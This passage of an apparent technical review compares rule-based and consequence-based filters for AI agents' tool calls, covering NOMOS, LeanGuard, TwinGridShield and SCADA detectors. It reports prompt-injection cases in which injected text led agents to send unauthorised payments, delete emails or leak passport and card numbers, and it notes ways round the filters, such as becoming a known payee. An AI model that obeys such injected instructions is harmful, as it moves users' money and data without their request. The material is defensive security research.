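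Before the vote, ordinary code checks whether each proposed rule can work. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest. Other proposals required the customer's approval to look up a flight, or tested an argument that the tool does not have.

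Such defects were common. The checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the 79 airline proposals and 13 percent of the 53 retail ones. Removing duplicates and minority proposals then left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, exactly when the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. This test requires an unfiltered agent to have already run long enough to produce such recordings.

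### Why the filter ignores what the agent claims

When the agent proposes a call, the NOMOS filter checks the tool, the arguments and a store of facts. It returns "allow", or "block" along with the clause that the call would break. The facts come only from fields in real tool results and from the user's messages.

Suppose an attacker injects text claiming that the owner has approved a transfer. The refund agent may accept the claim and repeat it. If the filter treated the agent's statement as evidence of approval, the attacker could satisfy the rule just by writing that sentence. Under NOMOS, the claim does not satisfy the rule because the owner never sent a message containing the approval. Flow whitelists on industrial networks are weaker in this respect because an attacker can forge the address they check.

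Each confirmation also covers only one attempt. In one test, a customer approved a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking, so the filter blocked the second attempt. This inconvenienced the customer, who ended up with a human agent, but an AI agent that retries freely can take actions very different from what the customer approved.

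Yu and colleagues first tested the filter without an attacker, on the simulated airline and shop in the τ²-bench benchmark. They checked the calls that changed something against a separate, hand-written set of rules. With the filter on, the share of these calls that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The airline's share without the filter is 36.8 percent, not 66.3, if one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes, so part of the improvement depends on a strict reading of the policy.

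### Reported attacks and calls that ran

AgentDojo supplies attacks but no company policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of policy for each of its four simulated settings. The banking page became three rules:

- The agent may pay only someone the user has named or someone in the account's transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user's own messages.
- The agent may make a change only if the user asked for one.

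Three rules are largely effective here because the attacks have much in common. Seven of the nine banking attacks depend on who receives a payment.

The table shows the share of attack runs that succeeded against two agents, one based on Google's Gemma (26 billion parameters) and one on Meta's Llama (70 billion). "Reported" is AgentDojo's count. "Ran" includes only the reported successes in which a malicious call that changed something got past the filter.

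| Setting | Agent | No filter | With filter: reported | With filter: ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Gemma | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Banking | Llama | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack | Gemma | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack | Llama | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Travel | Gemma | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Travel | Llama | 60.7% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Workspace | Gemma | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Workspace | Llama | 13.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

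In 240 of 572 filtered banking runs, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password, and the filter blocked it every time. The banking zeros are therefore not due to cautious agents.

The two counts differ most for Llama on Slack. All eleven reported successes involved the same attack, in which the agent invites an outsider to the workspace, adds the person to a channel and then removes them. AgentDojo scores this attack on the calls the agent attempted, so it counted each one as a success even though the filter had blocked all three calls. Most of the reported travel attacks only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, which a filter on tool calls cannot prevent.

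Three malicious calls did run in the travel setting. One sent an email, and the other two, one from each agent, created a calendar event for a hotel the attacker was promoting. The policy required the user to have requested the event's title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change.

The "ran" column leaves out harm from attacks that didn't achieve the attacker's goal. In eight workspace runs, injected text led the Llama agent to delete 37 of the user's emails. The filter had stopped the agent from sending data to the attacker, so AgentDojo recorded each attack as failed.

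### Injected payments to known payees

The same gap affects the banking results. In one attack, the injected text tells the agent to pay the attacker and to mention in the payment the account number of someone the user recently had pizza with. In 8 of 288 runs, the Gemma agent instead paid somebody in the user's transaction history, nearly always the pizza companion. It did the same in 7 of 144 further runs where the injected text also claimed that the user had approved everything. The payments totaled $710 in the first set of runs and $610 in the second.

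The Llama agent sent injected payments to known payees in 11 of 140 runs (7.9 percent), totalling $41,250. It sent $40,000 of this in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

The policy forbids these payments, although Yu and colleagues describe them as permitted. The payments satisfy the clause about recipients, but another clause forbids changes that nothing in the user's messages asks for, and a user who asks a question has not asked to send $40,000. The filter's third rule is meant to enforce that clause, but it treats a payment as requested whenever the user has named the recipient or the recipient is in the history. The rule about recipients already applies the same test, so the third rule adds no protection for payments.

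The attacker did not receive the money, so it is accurate to report zero theft. But the account holder still lost control of the money, and an attacker who was already a payee, such as a former supplier, would have been paid.

Becoming a known payee may also be easy. Yu and colleagues warn that someone could get into an account's history by sending it an unsolicited payment. The stranger who paid the refund agent's shop one cent would count as a known payee. AgentDojo's attacks can change the text of existing records but cannot create new ones, so the tests don't measure how often this would work.

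Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but they did not test one.

### What the rules cost in ordinary work

The filter also blocked legitimate work. With no attack under way, the Gemma agent's success rate fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent on Slack tasks and from 87.5 to 65.0 percent on workspace tasks. The drops in banking (79.2 to 70.8 percent) and travel (75.0 to 70.0 percent) were small enough to be due to chance.

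The difference depends on where the target of an action comes from. A bank customer usually names the person to pay, but a Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted, which requires opening a link the user never typed. The rule can't distinguish Bob's link from an attacker's. Even in banking, the filter blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. Progent, which has a model write a new policy for each request, did worse in the same banking test, where 5.6 percent of attacks succeeded and ordinary task success fell to 62.5 percent.

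The good results call for some caution. Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves, and some clauses for Slack, travel and workspace name exactly what the attacks target. They revised the banking policy after seeing it block ordinary tasks. They published every rule, but their company kept the compiler and the filter private, so nobody else can rerun the filtered tests.

### LeanGuard: a filter with a proof

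LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean 4, a language for programs and for mathematical proofs about them. The filter makes its decision as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

Under the first condition, the filter denies calls by default. The last condition covers missing evidence, so if the filter cannot read an order's status, it refuses the call, even where NOMOS's forbidden-action rules would allow it.

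Requirements can refer to the past, for example that the agent must already have looked up this order. Sankar and colleagues separately defined what such rules mean in temporal logic, which deals with the sequence of events, and proved that the filter's decision matches that definition for every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when the policy is built.

The proof rules out a class of programming errors in the filter, but it does not show that the Lean rules mean the same as the company's written policy. For τ²-bench, an AI tool drafted the rules from the policy text and people corrected them.

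Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks. Two versions of the filter stopped 1,702 calls in total. The table lists the reasons, and a call can appear in more than one row.

| Failure | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Invalid call | Using a tool that belongs to the customer's own phone | 551 |
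| Wrong order | Acting before identifying the customer | 411 |
| Prohibited by policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has already left | 157 |

These totals overstate the harm prevented. When the models ran without a filter, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Most of the other forbidden calls had no effect, although 33 is an undercount because a replay cannot show whether a customer had consented. With the filter on, no forbidden call changed anything, as had to be the case if the software worked.

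Task success was 72.7 percent without the filter. It fell to 68.9 percent when the filter only blocked calls, and to 70.9 percent when the filter also returned the rule that the call had failed. The drop to 70.9 percent could be due to chance. An explanation lets the agent ask for the missing confirmation instead of repeating the same call.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the filter cut the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. For instructions hidden in material that the agent read, the rate fell from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the agents in this test had permission only to read, so they could not make bookings or trades, and their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Sankar and colleagues accept that the setup overstates the protection, since an agent that can do very little is easy to protect.

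The telecom tasks are more informative because they rarely require changes. The success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

Across all the settings, 289 attacks still succeeded. In these attacks, the filter admitted no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill.

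### A security agent with six commands

The closest match to an industrial command set is the intrusion-response agent in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026). The agent reads security alerts, which often contain text that an attacker wrote, and proposes a response. If it could write its own commands, an attacker might be able to run code on every machine the company owns.

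The agent can therefore choose only from six intents: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the system supplies. The agent also supplies an argument, such as the address to block. Separate software then checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. Any other intent fails this check, as did any function code outside the 12 that Cheung and colleagues allowed their Modbus device. If both are valid, the software puts the argument into a prepared command and scans the result for unauthorised programs and suspicious characters.

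Koutidis and colleagues staged three attacks, and the agent proposed 41 actions. All 41 waited for human approval, and none was carried out. In 36 cases, the agent correctly proposed blocking the address behind a password-guessing attack. In one case, it proposed killing a process but supplied an argument that was not a process number, which the check on arguments would have rejected.

The third attack used a valid account. The right response was to disable the user, but the agent proposed four times to block the attacker's address. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a contained failure because blocking an address is on the list of permitted actions. The list kept the agent from doing anything more drastic, but the stolen account would still have worked from another address.

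The check on arguments has a similar limit. A pattern that matches IP addresses also matches the address of the company's own mail server. If an attacker gets that address into an alert, the agent may propose to block it, and the command will pass the check because it is well formed.

Koutidis and colleagues think their design suits industrial sites, where standards already call for restricted automatic responses, but they tested it only on ordinary computers and web traffic.

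### Rule engines in use

AWS made its filter available to all customers in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The filter sits at a gateway between agents and tools. Once an administrator attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks everything the rules do not permit. It also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always deny.

AWS's rules use some facts that the model can't alter. One sample rule gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The model can't change the customer's status because it comes from a login token. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the rule can only restrict it. AWS also checks the rules for contradictions, such as a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, or a prohibition on refunds under $500 that cancels a permission for refunds under $100.

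Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free, open-source software that does a similar job. Microsoft (2026) lists connections to several popular programs for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The toolkit checks each call against the rules in less than a tenth of a millisecond, then allows it, denies it or asks for approval.

The default in Microsoft's toolkit is riskier than that of AWS. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules. A developer can install it, forget the rule files and see the status "governed" on the dashboard while the toolkit blocks nothing. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for real use, which denies actions by default.

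Microsoft also acknowledges gaps in the rules. If they allow an agent to read a database and send Slack messages, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel. As of April 2026, the toolkit checked each call separately, and rules for sequences of calls were only planned. The toolkit also does not model the physical world, so a rule may approve a warehouse robot's move to a location where a person is standing.

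### What a guarantee assumes

A filter can guarantee something only about calls that pass through it. AWS's rules apply only to traffic through its gateway, so an agent that can also run general shell commands may reach the same service by another route. Sankar and colleagues state explicitly that their proof holds only if every call passes through the filter.

The facts a filter relies on must also be correct. In the LeanGuard tests, a second model stood in for the screen where customers confirm changes, and its mistakes sometimes created false records of consent. In NOMOS, some users wrote their requests as numbered lists, and the filter mistook the numbers 1 and 2 for names of files the user had mentioned. In two runs, it then let the agent delete files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders.

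The last assumption, that each rule matches its clause, is the hardest to check. The airline policy in the NOMOS tests allows passengers with basic economy tickets to change cabin, but the compiled rule blocked this along with all other changes. The shop's policy specifies where refunds may go, but the compiler produced no rule for that clause. This omission and one other account for 21 of the 40 violations that the filter let through in the shop. Neither a consistency check nor a proof about the filter can find a missing rule.

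The filter allowed the email in the travel tests even though all three assumptions held. The user had asked the Llama agent to write to a particular address, and injected text made the agent include the user's passport and credit card numbers. The policy only forbade sending such details to addresses the user had not named, so it did not cover this email.

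## The case for checking the effect instead of the command

Opening a circuit breaker to take a power line out of service is routine work. On a mild night, the other lines easily carry the extra power, but on a hot afternoon the same command from the same operator may overload a neighbouring line. A whitelist of commands would either allow the command in both cases or block it in both. Some engineers therefore prefer a consequence check, which tests the predicted state of the grid instead of the command.

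*IPAL* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 industrial detectors, describes attackers who send permitted traffic at the wrong time to push a system into a dangerous state. Operating limits like those of Sen and colleagues offer little protection against this, because most of them apply to one device at a time, regardless of the state of the rest of the grid.

A consequence check needs the current state of the system, a model that predicts the next state, and a description of which states are acceptable. An error in any of these can let a harmful command through.

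### Lists of dangerous states

One approach is to list the dangerous states and watch for them. Carcano, Nai Fovino and colleagues tried this for Modbus in *State-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems for SCADA Protocols, a Proof of Concept*, aiming to detect attacks in which each command is legitimate but the combination disrupts the system. *Distributed Intrusion Detection System for SCADA Protocols* (Nai Fovino, Masera and colleagues, 2010) describes a later version for larger plants that could also read DNP3, a protocol common in power grids.

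They give the example of a pipe that carries high-pressure steam, with two valves, V1 and V2. An intruder tells the controllers to close V2 and open V1. Each command is normal by itself, but together they may raise the pressure until the pipe bursts.

To notice this, the detector keeps a virtual image of the plant, which is a copy in software of the values in the controllers' registers. It updates the image from the commands and responses on the network. It also queries the controllers from time to time, because some values change without a command. After each update, it compares the image with a list of critical states, which engineers write as conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT. If each valve's register holds 100 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed, Nai Fovino and colleagues' rule for the pipe amounts to:

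V1 < 50 AND V2 > 50

This rule raises an alarm when V1 is mostly closed and V2 is mostly open. But in their description of the attack, the opposite positions cause the danger, so the rule would not raise an alarm as the pressure rose. Either the rule or the description is presumably a mistake. The mistake is still a useful warning, since the people who invented the method made it in an example with only two valves.

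A list of critical states is technically a blacklist, because the detector accepts any state not on it. Nai Fovino and colleagues think this is reasonable in a plant, where engineers have usually analysed the dangerous states already. One rule about the pipe covers every sequence of commands that leaves the valves in those positions, including sequences nobody has thought of.

They also concede that nobody can list every critical state of a system with hundreds of devices. They therefore divide the plant into subsystems, each with its own detector and a manageable list. When a local detector finds a critical state, it reports which of the subsystem's services are affected. A central detector then works out which other subsystems depend on those services and compares the result with a shorter list for the whole plant.

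The tests used equipment like that of a gas power plant, but they mostly measured speed. Checking 2,000 rules with two conditions each took about 10 milliseconds, and the detector raised every expected alert at data rates up to about 490 kilobits per second. Nai Fovino and colleagues did not measure how many dangerous situations the lists missed or how many false alarms they caused in a running plant.

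The 2010 detector also recognised a critical state only after the plant had entered it, and the paper left prediction for future work. Carcano (2013), in *Advanced security aspects on Industrial Control Network*, added the concept of state proximity, meaning how close the plant is to a critical state, which could give operators some warning. *Critical State-Based Filtering System for Securing SCADA Network Protocols* applied the same analysis in a filter, which can stop a command instead of reporting it.

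### Power-flow checks on grid commands

Engineers can identify dangerous states in a power grid by calculating how much power each line would carry and comparing it with the line's limit, so they do not have to list those states by hand. The calculation, called power-flow analysis, represents the grid as a set of buses, the points (roughly, substations) where lines, generators and consumers connect.

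Grid operators already use power-flow analysis to prepare for accidents, usually by checking what would happen if any single component failed. But an attacker can disconnect several lines at once, and a single DNP3 packet can operate several breakers in the same substation. The packet uses one byte to identify each breaker, so changing a few bytes in a genuine packet changes which breakers open.

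*Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) simulated such attacks on a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 buses. Opening ten lines at random seldom overloaded another line. But when the attacker chose three lines already carrying more than 70 percent of their limit, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The model has over 3,300 lines, so there are more than six billion possible sets of three. An operator can't check them all in advance, especially because the results change with the load.

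Lin and colleagues analysed only the commands that someone actually sent. They connected Bro, a program that monitors network traffic, to power-flow software. Bro reads each DNP3 packet and ignores requests for measurements, which change nothing. If a packet contains a command that could change the grid, Bro extracts the details, such as which breakers to open. The power-flow software then calculates how the command would affect the grid, given its latest known state, and raises an alarm if any line would exceed its limit.

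Few commands need this check. *Semantic Security Analysis of SCADA Networks to Detect Malicious Control Commands*, an earlier paper by the same group, describes a simulated day of traffic with about 77,000 requests for readings and 2,700 commands that could change something. Real networks may have a different mix, but the paper points out that people issue many of the critical commands by hand, often minutes apart.

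The calculation is useless if an intruder can falsify the readings it starts from. Lin and colleagues therefore put another monitor in each substation to take readings directly from the sensors. The monitors compare data over an encrypted connection, which can reveal a reading or command that somebody altered in transit. The method still fails if the sensors themselves are compromised, but Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to tamper physically with many sensors at different sites.

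Lin, Slagell and colleagues (2012), in *Using a Specification-based Intrusion Detection System to Extend the DNP3 Protocol*, had proposed a simpler protection against forged commands, requiring each manual command on the network to match an entry in the control centre's logs. This rule can catch a forgery even if its effect would be harmless, which a power-flow check can't do.

### Speed, accuracy and reclosing the breaker

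The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so software solves them by repeated approximation. "DC power flow" replaces them with linear equations that can be solved in one step, although the grid still carries alternating current. Lin and colleagues developed a compromise that starts from the last known state, accepts a less precise answer and limits the number of repetitions. When a command would open several lines, the limit is the average number of repetitions needed when each line is opened alone.

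| Method | Time on the 2,736-bus grid | Errors compared with the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | About 600 ms | – |
| Lin and colleagues' compromise | Under 200 ms | Missed 0.01% of overloads on average; false alarms of at most 0.78% |
| DC power flow | 10 to 100 times faster than the full calculation | Missed up to 20% of overloads, on a 30-bus grid |

The 0.01 percent figure measures how closely the compromise matches the full calculation when both use the same data and line limits, not how often the detector would be wrong about a real grid.

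The speed of the analysis matters because Lin and colleagues chose not to hold commands back. Delaying a command until the analysis was complete could mean intercepting every normal operation. Instead, they let the breaker open, and the relay that controls it closes it again if the analysis finds the command dangerous, similar to what relays already do after a lightning strike. Opening the breaker takes up to 167 milliseconds, and the relay then waits another 500, so the analysis has 667 milliseconds. The full calculation would leave only about 67 milliseconds to spare.

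The dangerous command therefore takes effect briefly. Reclosing the breaker works only if the overload has not yet spread through the grid, and this approach suits breaker commands better than irreversible actions. A false alarm would also undo a legitimate command. The operator would then have to turn the detection off, repeat the command and turn it back on, and an intruder at the operator's workstation could presumably do the same.

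### Invariants from the design of a water plant

An invariant is a relationship that always holds while a plant is working properly. For example, the change in a tank's water volume must equal the water that flowed in minus the water that flowed out. If 2 litres a second flow in and 0.5 litres a second flow out, the tank should gain 90 litres in a minute. If the level sensor shows no change, either something has broken or someone has falsified a reading.

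Checking a physical invariant helps catch false measurements like those that Sen and colleagues' detector missed. A level of 600 litres may be well within the tank's limits but impossible given the flows of the last minute. The check compares what happened, or what the sensors reported, with what the physics requires. It doesn't predict a command's effect before the command runs, so it is more a way of detecting attacks than of blocking them.

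An attacker who controls several devices can try to keep their readings consistent with each other. Adepu and Mathur (2016), in *Distributed Detection of Single-Stage Multipoint Cyber Attacks in a Water Treatment Plant*, studied attacks on two or more sensors or actuators in the same stage. They derived invariants from the design of each stage and tested them on a plant with 42 sensors and actuators. The method was highly effective but had limits. Water flows from one stage into the next, so even if an attacker falsifies all the readings in one stage, they may still contradict the readings in a neighbouring stage.

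In *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016), Adepu and Mathur programmed a single invariant into one controller, then launched three types of stealthy attack intended to make a tank overflow or to reduce the plant's output. Even this simple experiment revealed difficulties in using invariants in a working plant.

Experts who know the particular process must also find the invariants, analysing each plant separately, according to *InvarLLM* (2024). Their sources may be wrong because equipment ages and manuals can be inaccurate, as Umer and Jilani (2022) note in *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. In one water plant, the manufacturer's documents and the controllers' programs gave a tank's upper limit as 1,100 litres. But the sensor data showed that the limit in practice was 900, so a rule based on the documents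 would have allowed 200 litres too many.

Real measurements are noisy, so an invariant also needs some tolerance, and an attacker can make slow changes that stay within it.

### TwinGridShield: a check on an AI agent's grid commands

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies the look-ahead check to AI agents that operate a power grid. An attacker might alter a work order so that it tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code, and the agent may respond with a well-formed command. Rafy's filter assumes the agent might propose any valid command, for any reason, and calculates what each one would do. It does not try to recognise the injected text.

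The agent has no direct access to the equipment. It can propose only four types of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting part of the load at a bus, or doing nothing. The filter applies the proposal to a read-only copy of the grid's current state, solves the DC power-flow equations and uses this rule:

G(x, a) = 1[schema(a)] · 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

x is the current state and a is the proposed action. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so G equals 1 only if both conditions are true. The first condition is the ordinary format check: the command must be one of the four types, name a real device and have values in the permitted ranges. In the second condition, f̂(x, a) is the state the model predicts after the action, and S is the set of safe states. A state is safe if the grid has not split into separate parts, no line or generator exceeds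 its limits, and the disconnected load stays within both a total limit and a separate limit for critical customers.

If G is 1, the filter releases the command. If G is 0, it takes no action on the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid out of S, assuming that every command passes through the filter, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model exactly predicts the quantities that S depends on. Good engineering can come close to satisfying the first two assumptions, but the third is never quite true of a real grid.

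### One line-opening command on a three-bus grid

Take a grid with three buses, A, B and C. A power station at A supplies 30 MW to a town at B and 60 MW to a factory at C. Three identical lines connect A to B, A to C, and B to C, and each can carry 70 MW.

In the DC model, the flow from bus i to bus j is

f = b(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where θ is the voltage angle at each bus and b describes how easily the line carries power. The flows into and out of each bus must also balance its supply and demand. If we choose units in which b is 1 and set the angle at A to 0, the solution is θ = −40 at B and θ = −50 at C. The line from A to B therefore carries 40 MW, the line from A to C carries 50 MW, and 10 MW flows from B to C.

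Now the agent proposes opening the line from A to C. The line exists and the command has the right format, so the first condition holds. Without that line, all the power for the factory has to travel through B. The model gives new angles of −90 at B and −150 at C, so 90 MW would flow from A to B and 60 MW from B to C. The flow from A to B is 20 MW above that line's rating, so the predicted state is outside S and the filter blocks the command.

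At night, when both customers use half as much power, the same command is acceptable.

| Line | Rating | Flow before, day | Flow after, day | Flow after, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 70 MW | 40 MW | **90 MW** | 45 MW |
| A to C | 70 MW | 50 MW | Open | Open |
| B to C | 70 MW | 10 MW | 60 MW | 30 MW |
| Verdict | | | Blocked | Released |

The filter would make the same decision if an honest engineer had written the work order. This helps during the day, when the honest order would also have overloaded the line. At night, however, the filter would release the command even if an attacker had asked for it. As Rafy acknowledges, checking a command's consequences does not show whether its purpose is legitimate. The intruder's command to set a 36 kW inverter to zero at noon would probably pass too, because a grid with a normal reserve can lose 36 kW without overloading anything.

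### The 14-bus study

Rafy tested the filter in 1,000 trials on a standard model grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. Loads varied randomly, and half the trials included an attack. Each proposed command went through four setups, and the table shows how many unsafe commands each setup released.

| Setup | 500 attacked trials | 500 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 421 | 40 |
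| Format check only | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

TwinGridShield blocked no safe commands and took less than half a millisecond in 95 percent of trials. Half of the 461 commands it stopped would have opened a line. Most of the rest would have changed a generator's output, which can also overload a line, though it may look less drastic.

The commands in this experiment came from a random source, not a language model. Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time under attack and 6 percent of the time otherwise, so the count of 421 unsafe commands does not measure how often prompt injection would succeed against a real agent. The format check also could not have caught any unsafe commands, because every command in the pool had a valid format.

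The text filter was a weak baseline. It checked for four visible signs of injection, so it missed disguised instructions and those planted in a retrieved procedure. But its failure in the ordinary trials would be hard to fix, because those 40 unsafe commands were the agent's own mistakes and there was no suspicious text to find.

TwinGridShield's zero needs the most careful interpretation. Rafy used the same DC model, grid data and limits to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release, so anything but zero would have meant a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and describes the zero as confirmation that the software follows its own rule.

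### When the model is wrong

In a separate, more informative experiment, Rafy kept the filter's original model but judged the results using a grid that differed from that model. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount up to a given maximum. In the other, every line's true rating was lower than the model's. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the filter accepted.

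| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | Ratings too high by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads did less damage than errors in the ratings, which all went in the dangerous direction. The load errors were random, with some loads higher than measured and others lower, so their effects on a line partly cancelled out.

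Suppose that in the three-bus grid, the town uses 20 MW and the factory 40 MW. Opening the line from A to C would put 60 MW on the line from A to B, and the filter would release the command because the model gives that line a rating of 70 MW. If the line's true rating is 20 percent lower, at 56 MW, the command would overload it. Such an error is plausible because a line can safely carry less power in hot, still weather, and the rating in the database may be for a cooler day.

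An operator can compensate by using lower ratings in the model. With a rating of 56 MW, the filter would block this command, but it would do so even on days when the line could carry the full 70 MW. Rafy recommends such margins but did not test them, so the number of legitimate commands they would block is unknown. In the experiment, the filter blocked no safe commands at any level of error, which suggests there may be some room for more caution.

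The load figures are probably optimistic if the attacker can influence the measurements. Random errors tend to cancel, but an attacker would choose errors that add up, for example by making the load behind one line look small. Rafy's filter does not check the state estimate it receives, and the study does not cover deliberate falsification. Something like the substation monitors of Lin and colleagues would have to guard against that.

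The DC equations add another error even when all the data are correct. Rafy used them for both the filter and the altered grid, so the experiment could not reveal this error. Lin and colleagues compared DC power flow with the full calculation on a 30-bus grid and found that the DC version missed up to a fifth of the overloads. That grid and its limits differ from Rafy's, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it is a good reason to use the full equations. DC power flow also leaves out voltage limits, so the filter could not enforce the local voltage rule that an engineer might want for a solar inverter.

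A filter can also approve unsafe commands when its model of the grid is out of date. On the three-bus grid at night, opening either the line from A to B or the line from A to C is safe, but opening both cuts off the town and the factory. If the agent proposes both commands before the filter updates its model, the filter may approve each one because the model still shows the other line in service. Rafy's trials did not test this, since they involved single actions on up-to-date states. A filter could avoid the problem by adding each released command to its model immediately, without waiting for new measurements.

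### Dry runs and database constraints

Most AI agents do not operate power grids, and no equation predicts the effect of an email or a discount. But for some tools, the system that would carry out the action can calculate the resulting state itself.

Databases have checked the effects of commands for decades. A program can make a change provisionally, as part of a transaction. The database checks the result against its constraints, which are conditions the stored data must satisfy. It then either makes the change permanent or undoes it.

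The owner of the shop that uses the refund agent could add a database constraint that no account may receive more in refunds than it has paid. Refunding Anna's 40 euros to the account she paid from satisfies this constraint. If the injected text makes the agent try to send 95 euros to the stranger, the database rejects the entry because the stranger's account has paid only one cent. The constraint would also stop an agent that has read a planted claim that an earlier refund never arrived from refunding the order again.

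The constraint has to limit refunds per account rather than per customer. Otherwise, the agent could record a payment of 40 euros as Anna's refund and send it to the stranger. The database also has to accept the refund before the bank receives the payment instruction, because undoing a database entry does not bring back money that has left the account.

In one respect, this is a better check than a power-flow model, because the database uses the actual records instead of an estimate. It can also lock the records so that two refunds cannot both be checked against the same outdated balance. But the check is limited to what the records contain. If a stranger's payment of 95 euros later turns out to be fraudulent, the constraint will already have allowed a refund of 95 euros.

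Other tools offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, a delete command might first list the files it would delete, and a filter could block the command if any were outside the project's folder. This catches a harmless-looking pattern that matches thousands of files, which a rule about the command's text might miss. The tool's developer has to make sure that the real run does what the dry run reported, and the files must not change in between.

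Even a perfect prediction is of limited use if nobody can specify which outcomes are acceptable. A dry run would have correctly listed the emails that an agent deleted in the NOMOS tests, but the agent deleted fewer than five per run on average, and people often delete that many. The injected payments to known payees would also have met any constraint on the balance, as long as the account had enough money.

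If a tool has no dry run, a language model can simulate the tool and predict what a command would do, though the prediction can be wrong. Rafy notes that such sandboxes can expose risky behaviour before an agent touches a real system, but does not consider them a substitute for a deterministic calculation when the agent is operating a grid.

The immediate result of sending an email is easy to predict, since the recipient will have the message and everything in it. The hard part is deciding which of the people a user writes to should receive, say, a passport number.

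## The case for rules that follow the task and the history

Whether an agent should email someone a passport number depends on what the user asked for. A visa office may need the number, but a hotel the user only wanted to compare with others does not. Some researchers conclude that a filter can't evaluate a tool call properly without access to the request behind it.

A solar inverter has one function, so an engineer can write its rules once. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, argue that a general-purpose agent has no such single function. Its developer knows in advance only that it should do what the user asks, which is too broad to turn into useful rules. In their view, the rules must come from the current request and take account of what the agent has already done and learned.

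### A refund on Monday and a summary on Tuesday

Suppose the shop owner's refund agent also does other office work, such as paying suppliers and writing reports. On Monday, the owner types "Give Anna back the 40 euros she paid last week." On Tuesday, the owner asks for a summary of last week's payments. Both tasks start with `list_transactions`, which returns the stranger's injected text. The agent needs `send_money` for the refund, but any payment it made while writing the summary would be unauthorised.

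A fixed list of tools has to cover both days. If it includes `send_money`, the injected text can make the agent pay the stranger while it writes the summary. If it leaves out `send_money`, the agent can't send Anna her refund.

More detailed fixed rules only partly solve this. A cap of 100 euros makes each theft smaller. Another rule could allow payments only to accounts that have paid the shop. That would block most thefts, but it would also block payments to suppliers. On Tuesday, it would still let the agent refund every customer from the past week, although nobody asked for that.

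The argument is weaker for an agent that handles only refunds. A database constraint on refunds per account would protect the shop fairly well whatever the owner asked, and Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit single-purpose agents. A fixed policy has to permit more when an agent's job is broader.

### Conseca and Progent: a new policy for each request

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. The model is given the request, the tool documentation and any information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of emails, because an attacker could have written them.

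In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting any email.

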